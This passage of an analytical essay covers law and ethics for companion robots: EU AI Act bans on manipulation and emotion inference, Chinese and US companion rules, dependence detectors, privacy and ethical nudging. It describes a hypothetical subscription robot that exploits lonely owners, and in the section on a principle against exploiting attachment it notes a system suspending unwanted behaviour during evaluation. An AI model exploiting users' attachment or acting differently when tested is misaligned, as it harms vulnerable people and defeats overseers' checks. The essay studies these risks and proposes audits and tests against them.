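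The European Commission reads the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate without any human intending it, and cites Carroll and colleagues in support. On this reading, the company could not defend itself by saying that nobody told the robot to target lonely people and that a planner rewarded for sales discovered the tactic. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. But the Act uses the word "purposefully", and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, so a court could require more evidence of purpose than the guidelines do.

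To show that the pitch distorted behaviour, a regulator could compare it with a plain offer. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 lonely owners subscribe after a plain offer and 150 after the robot's pitch. The regulator would not need to identify the 90 extra subscribers, because the Commission considers it enough that a technique is likely to distort behaviour. But a clearer advertisement can also raise sales, so the regulator would still have to show that the pitch made people's decisions less informed. Regulators usually consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but when a system tailors its influence to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead.

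Harm is the hardest element to prove. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms add up. In one of its examples, a companion app makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide. In another, a companion's human-like design just makes it more engaging, and the Commission does not expect significant harm. The subscription robot falls between these examples. The subscription costs €360 a year, which many people could afford, but it might lead to further spending, since Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which one-sided emotional attachments encouraged impulse buying. Without evidence of further spending or dependence, the ban probably would not apply.

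The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which the AI Act leaves in force, may protect the owner better. It forbids misleading and aggressive sales methods that are likely to change what an average consumer buys, whether or not they cause significant harm.

### Vulnerable groups and permitted influence

A breach of the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is easier to prove in one respect, because a regulator need not show that the person's decision was less informed. The regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, and the vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The European Commission says loneliness is not such a situation because anyone can experience it, although the ban on manipulation may apply when someone exploits it.

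If the robot's owner were 85, a regulator could argue that the robot exploited a vulnerability due to age, since the Commission mentions the isolation many older people experience. A recently widowed 45-year-old could be just as lonely but would not have this protection, because the ban protects people by group even though the robot estimates each person's loneliness.

Two of the Commission's examples involve physical machines. An AI-powered toy rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. A robot meant to assist older people forces them into activities and seriously damages their mental health. The Commission adds that ordinary toys and assistive robots are not banned.

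Other exceptions depend on purpose and consent. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation, exempts lawful medical treatment, for example when a patient explicitly consents to it, and ordinary, lawful advertising. The guidelines also allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The ban would not protect a smoker who objected because they had not agreed to subliminal influence, so designers who want to respect that objection need a stricter rule than the law.

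### Inferring emotions at work and in education

The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and educational institutions, except for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. It applies even if a system never manipulates or harms anyone. Lawmakers doubted that such systems work reliably across cultures and situations, and workers and students would find it hard to refuse them.

The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which is data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. A robot may detect that a worker is smiling but may not infer that the worker is happy. Fatigue and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so a car may check whether a professional driver is drowsy.

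A factory robot that estimates where a worker thinks the bolts are is inferring a belief, not an emotion. Trust is harder to classify. It is an attitude, but the Commission warns that companies cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion such as anger an "angry attitude". A robot that estimated trust from a worker's face or hormone levels would therefore run more legal risk than one that counted how often the worker corrected it.

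The guidelines also leave manufacturers unsure whether the ban covers robots that only predict movement. The Commission reads the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, and wants both understood broadly. Taken literally, this could include a robot arm that watches a worker's eyes and hands to predict which part they mean to pick up. The safety exception should apply if the arm used the prediction to avoid hitting the worker, but might not if it used the prediction to work faster. Nearly all of the Commission's examples concern feelings, so a court might well decide that the ban doesn't cover predicting an ordinary reach.

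Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. Companies must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Professional users of emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. Private users are exempt from such duties, so if the law treated the owner of a home robot as its user, it is unclear who would have to inform the owner.

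### What has changed in 2026

The rules for enforcing the bans began to apply on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans themselves, so courts and regulators have had little time to test the Commission's interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented, since each country designates its own authorities.

In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed whether the list of bans needed to change. According to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most participating member states saw no need yet. In a public consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. Several respondents raised addictive design and AI companions. The Commission replied that existing bans cover the most harmful cases, but promised to monitor both. It also examined a database of 3,791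 reported AI incidents, which draws mainly on news coverage and so would easily miss cases such as a person quietly paying for a subscription they do not need.

The EU added to the list of prohibited practices in July, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They apply from December 2026, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The bans do not address loneliness, trust or false beliefs.

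### Laws that require a machine to notice distress

The EU restricts what machines may infer about emotions, while China and some US states require certain machines to look for signs of distress. China issued its final rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style in continuing emotional interaction with the public, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A talking companion robot seems to fit this definition, but a robot that only fetches objects would not.

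New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. They cover less than the Chinese rules:

| | In force since | What the provider must look for | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services, and remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| California | January 2026 | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services, and remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
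| China | July 2026 | Emotional distress and excessive use | Intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use |

The entries for China come from Xinhua (2026), the state news agency. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the two American laws with the draft of the Chinese rules. Xin argues that the American approach lets people decide what kind of relationship they want with a machine and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and aims to protect their wider social relationships. By that reasoning, if a man happily talked to a robot for eight hours a day, New York might treat this as his own choice, while China might treat him as needing protection.

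A company can't intervene when someone becomes dependent unless it looks for dependence. Suppose 2% of a service's 100,000 users are dependent. A detector that finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 1,800 | 200 |
| Other users | 4,900 | 93,100 |

Only 27% of the people flagged are dependent, and the company has to monitor all 100,000 users to find them. It also gets a list of the people who would find it hardest to leave, which is the information the subscription robot needed. A rule meant to protect people from exploitation can therefore give a company a reason and a legal justification to build the tool for exploiting them.

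The effect of a false alarm would also depend on what the robot does next. Reminding 4,900 people to take a break would take a few seconds of each person's time, but calling their relatives would reveal a private and mistaken suspicion about them. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence before a robot takes a more intrusive step.

Some protections don't require inferring a person's mental state. A timer can remind everyone to take a break after three hours, although it will interrupt people who are fine and miss someone who depends on a short conversation every night. A law could also ban artificial companions from pleading with users who say goodbye, so companies would not need to know which users are lonely. Neither method would help someone in a suicidal crisis. In that case, the machine has to detect danger from what the person is saying, but it can do so within the current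 conversation, without keeping a long-term score of their dependence.

A detector also raises the question of who counts as vulnerable. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that the final Chinese rules define vulnerable groups too narrowly and should also consider a person's mental condition. This change would protect the lonely 45-year-old whom the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities leaves out, but it would require companies to collect or infer more sensitive information about everyone.

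### Who may use the estimate

People can usually decide what to tell a robot, but not what it infers from their behaviour. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face with high-speed cameras while searching their entire public social media record. A human salesperson also notices a hesitant expression, but the customer can see the salesperson looking. Robots can also invite disclosure, and Berzuk and colleagues cite one that got people to share intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets".

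In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats an estimate about an identifiable person as personal data, even if the estimate is wrong. Sensitive data, such as health data, have stronger protection, and in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive information indirectly. An estimate that someone is depressed would probably count as sensitive, and an estimate that someone is lonely might. An estimate that someone distrusts a robot arm would usually be ordinary personal data, which a company can sometimes use without consent.

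The GDPR also gives people a right to see their data and correct errors. Correction works well for a wrong address but less well for an estimate that someone is 70% likely to be lonely. The person may say they are not lonely, but people can deny loneliness out of embarrassment. A company could record their answer and let them switch off any use of the estimate, without settling who is right.

According to Xinhua, China's rules give users full control over their personal data. This can conflict with the duty to limit excessive use, because users who delete their history also delete any evidence that they have become dependent. Adults should probably be free to do this, even though some will do it to avoid a limit that would have helped them, but the case for keeping the record is stronger for children.

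The most useful safeguard would be to prevent a company from reusing a safety estimate for sales. The robot could calculate the estimate on its own hardware, use it only to choose a safety response and then delete it. An inspector could test whether the sales program used it anyway by running the same simulated conversation many times, with the loneliness estimate set to 10% in half of the runs and 90% in the others. A difference in how often the robot offered the subscription would show that the estimate affected sales. The inspector would also have to vary the owner's tone of voice and number of visitors, because a sales program could use those clues directly.

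Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. Outsiders will be able to tell from these figures that a detector is in use, but not how many people it missed.

### A principle against exploiting attachment

In 2010, experts convened by two UK research councils drew up five principles for robotics. One is that designers should not make robots that deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and should make clear that robots are machines. The experts did not object to a robot toy that comforts someone who can't look after a pet. But they warned that once a person is attached to the toy, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge the owner to meet them. The subscription robot does much the same when it claims to have missed its owner.

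To follow this principle, an engineer could forbid the robot to mention feelings or needs when it asks for money, more time or personal information. Inspectors could check a scripted robot by reading its lines. For a robot that uses a language model, they could run thousands of simulated conversations and count violations. They would find common failures but could miss rare ones, especially if the robot behaved differently when it detected a test. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of a system that suspends unwanted behaviour during evaluation.

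The experts also wanted people to be able to find out what a robot really is and what its maker designed it to do. An engineer could add a button that makes the robot say that it has no feelings and that its maker profits from subscriptions. The button would be easy to test, but Berzuk and colleagues doubt that such knowledge is enough for people to resist a robot's social appeal. A rule against the appeal itself would not depend on people's ability to resist it.

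The principle does not define who is vulnerable. If a manufacturer decides, it has a financial reason to define the group narrowly. A simpler rule would forbid emotional sales pitches to anyone. Some adults might lose a performance they enjoyed, but the manufacturer would not have to judge who needs protection.

Carli and Najjar's proposal to design for the minimum necessary trust also needs a way to test how much trust is necessary. Suppose 94% of people take the right pills on time with a medicine robot that has a plain panel, and 95% do with one that has a smiling face. If the difference is no more than chance, the panel is the better choice under their principle. If the face really prevents one missed dose in 100, someone has to weigh that benefit against the risk that people will believe the robot on subjects it has no information about. The manufacturer can measure both effects, but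 doctors and patients are better placed to decide which matters more.

### Robots that nudge people to behave better

In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin consider a more ambitious use of influence: whether a companion robot should nudge its owner to behave more ethically. For instance, a robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. Borenstein and Arkin illustrate the idea with John Rawls's theory of justice, in which everyone has equal basic liberties and social inequalities must benefit the worst off.

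One objection is that a robot should not try to improve its owner's character. Borenstein and Arkin point out that designers already influence behaviour through the things they make, but accept that this doesn't make it right. They distinguish between nudges that people have to switch on, nudges they can switch off and nudges they cannot avoid. Adults who ask a robot to remind them to be generous have decided for themselves what counts as an improvement, but if the robot nudges by default, its manufacturer decides for anyone who doesn't find the setting to turn it off.

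It is also unclear whose ethics the robot should promote. Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, and we cannot use his principles to decide whether a child should share a favourite toy with a cousin who breaks things. Borenstein and Arkin use his theory as an illustration, so a designer could choose another, but every choice will conflict with some families' values. Letting parents choose would reduce the problem, since they already make such decisions. But they could then use the robot to enforce values that the child has reason to reject.

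A child might also learn to share only to please the robot. A defender of the robot could reply that parents praise children too, and that children often acquire a habit before they understand the reasons for it. This reply is convincing if the child keeps sharing when the robot is away. Researchers could remove the robot from the home and, several weeks later, compare children who had it with children who did not. If those who had it shared no more than the others, the robot would have controlled their behaviour without teaching them much.

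An engineer could test whether a nudge respects adults' wishes by asking them beforehand what they want. Suppose 200 people own a robot that encourages donations to charity. Half say they want to give more, and half say they do not.

| | Gave without the nudge | Gave with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to give more | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Did not want to give more | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

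In this invented result, the nudge helped 20 people do what they had wanted and led 20 others to do what they had said they did not want to do. An engineer who looked only at total donations would miss the difference. Some people in the second group might be glad afterwards, so researchers should ask them again a month later. But the robot can avoid the problem by nudging only people who ask to be nudged.

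The robot's body also affects whether people can refuse. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand someone an object but cannot take it back, so the person is left with it. If such a robot offered a donation envelope, refusing would be awkward even if the robot said nothing. To prevent this, engineers would have to give the robot a way to take the envelope back, and testers would have to try refusing it.

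### Standards and committees

In 2017 the engineering association IEEE began work on P7008, a standard for ethical nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. Its definition of a nudge is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's because it includes hidden suggestions and manipulations. IEEE had not published P7008 by 2024, when it published a related standard, IEEE 7014, on systems that recognise or imitate emotions and other mental states. Companies do not have to follow either standard unless a law or contract requires it.

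A nudging standard could require a company to list every nudge in a robot, state each one's purpose, name the person who approved it and record how users can refuse it. An auditor could check all of this. The subscription robot might fail the audit, because its maker would have to write down that it targets lonely people. But a company could complete the paperwork for a harmful nudge by describing its purpose as "improving wellbeing". To catch that, the standard would need to require evidence of what happened to users, including those who stopped using the robot.

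Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion* reports that China issued separate rules in March 2026 requiring organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Certain high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat these reviews as a foundation for the rules on human-like services. They also point to new Chinese standards for humanoid robots, which cover physical safety and responsibility.

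A committee can reject the subscription robot before anyone buys it, which is better than fining its maker after lonely people have paid. But members appointed by the company may find it hard to block a profitable product. Even independent members can't know whether a particular owner wants to be left alone or encouraged to give to charity or go out more. But they can require the company to let the owner choose, and to test that the robot follows that choice.
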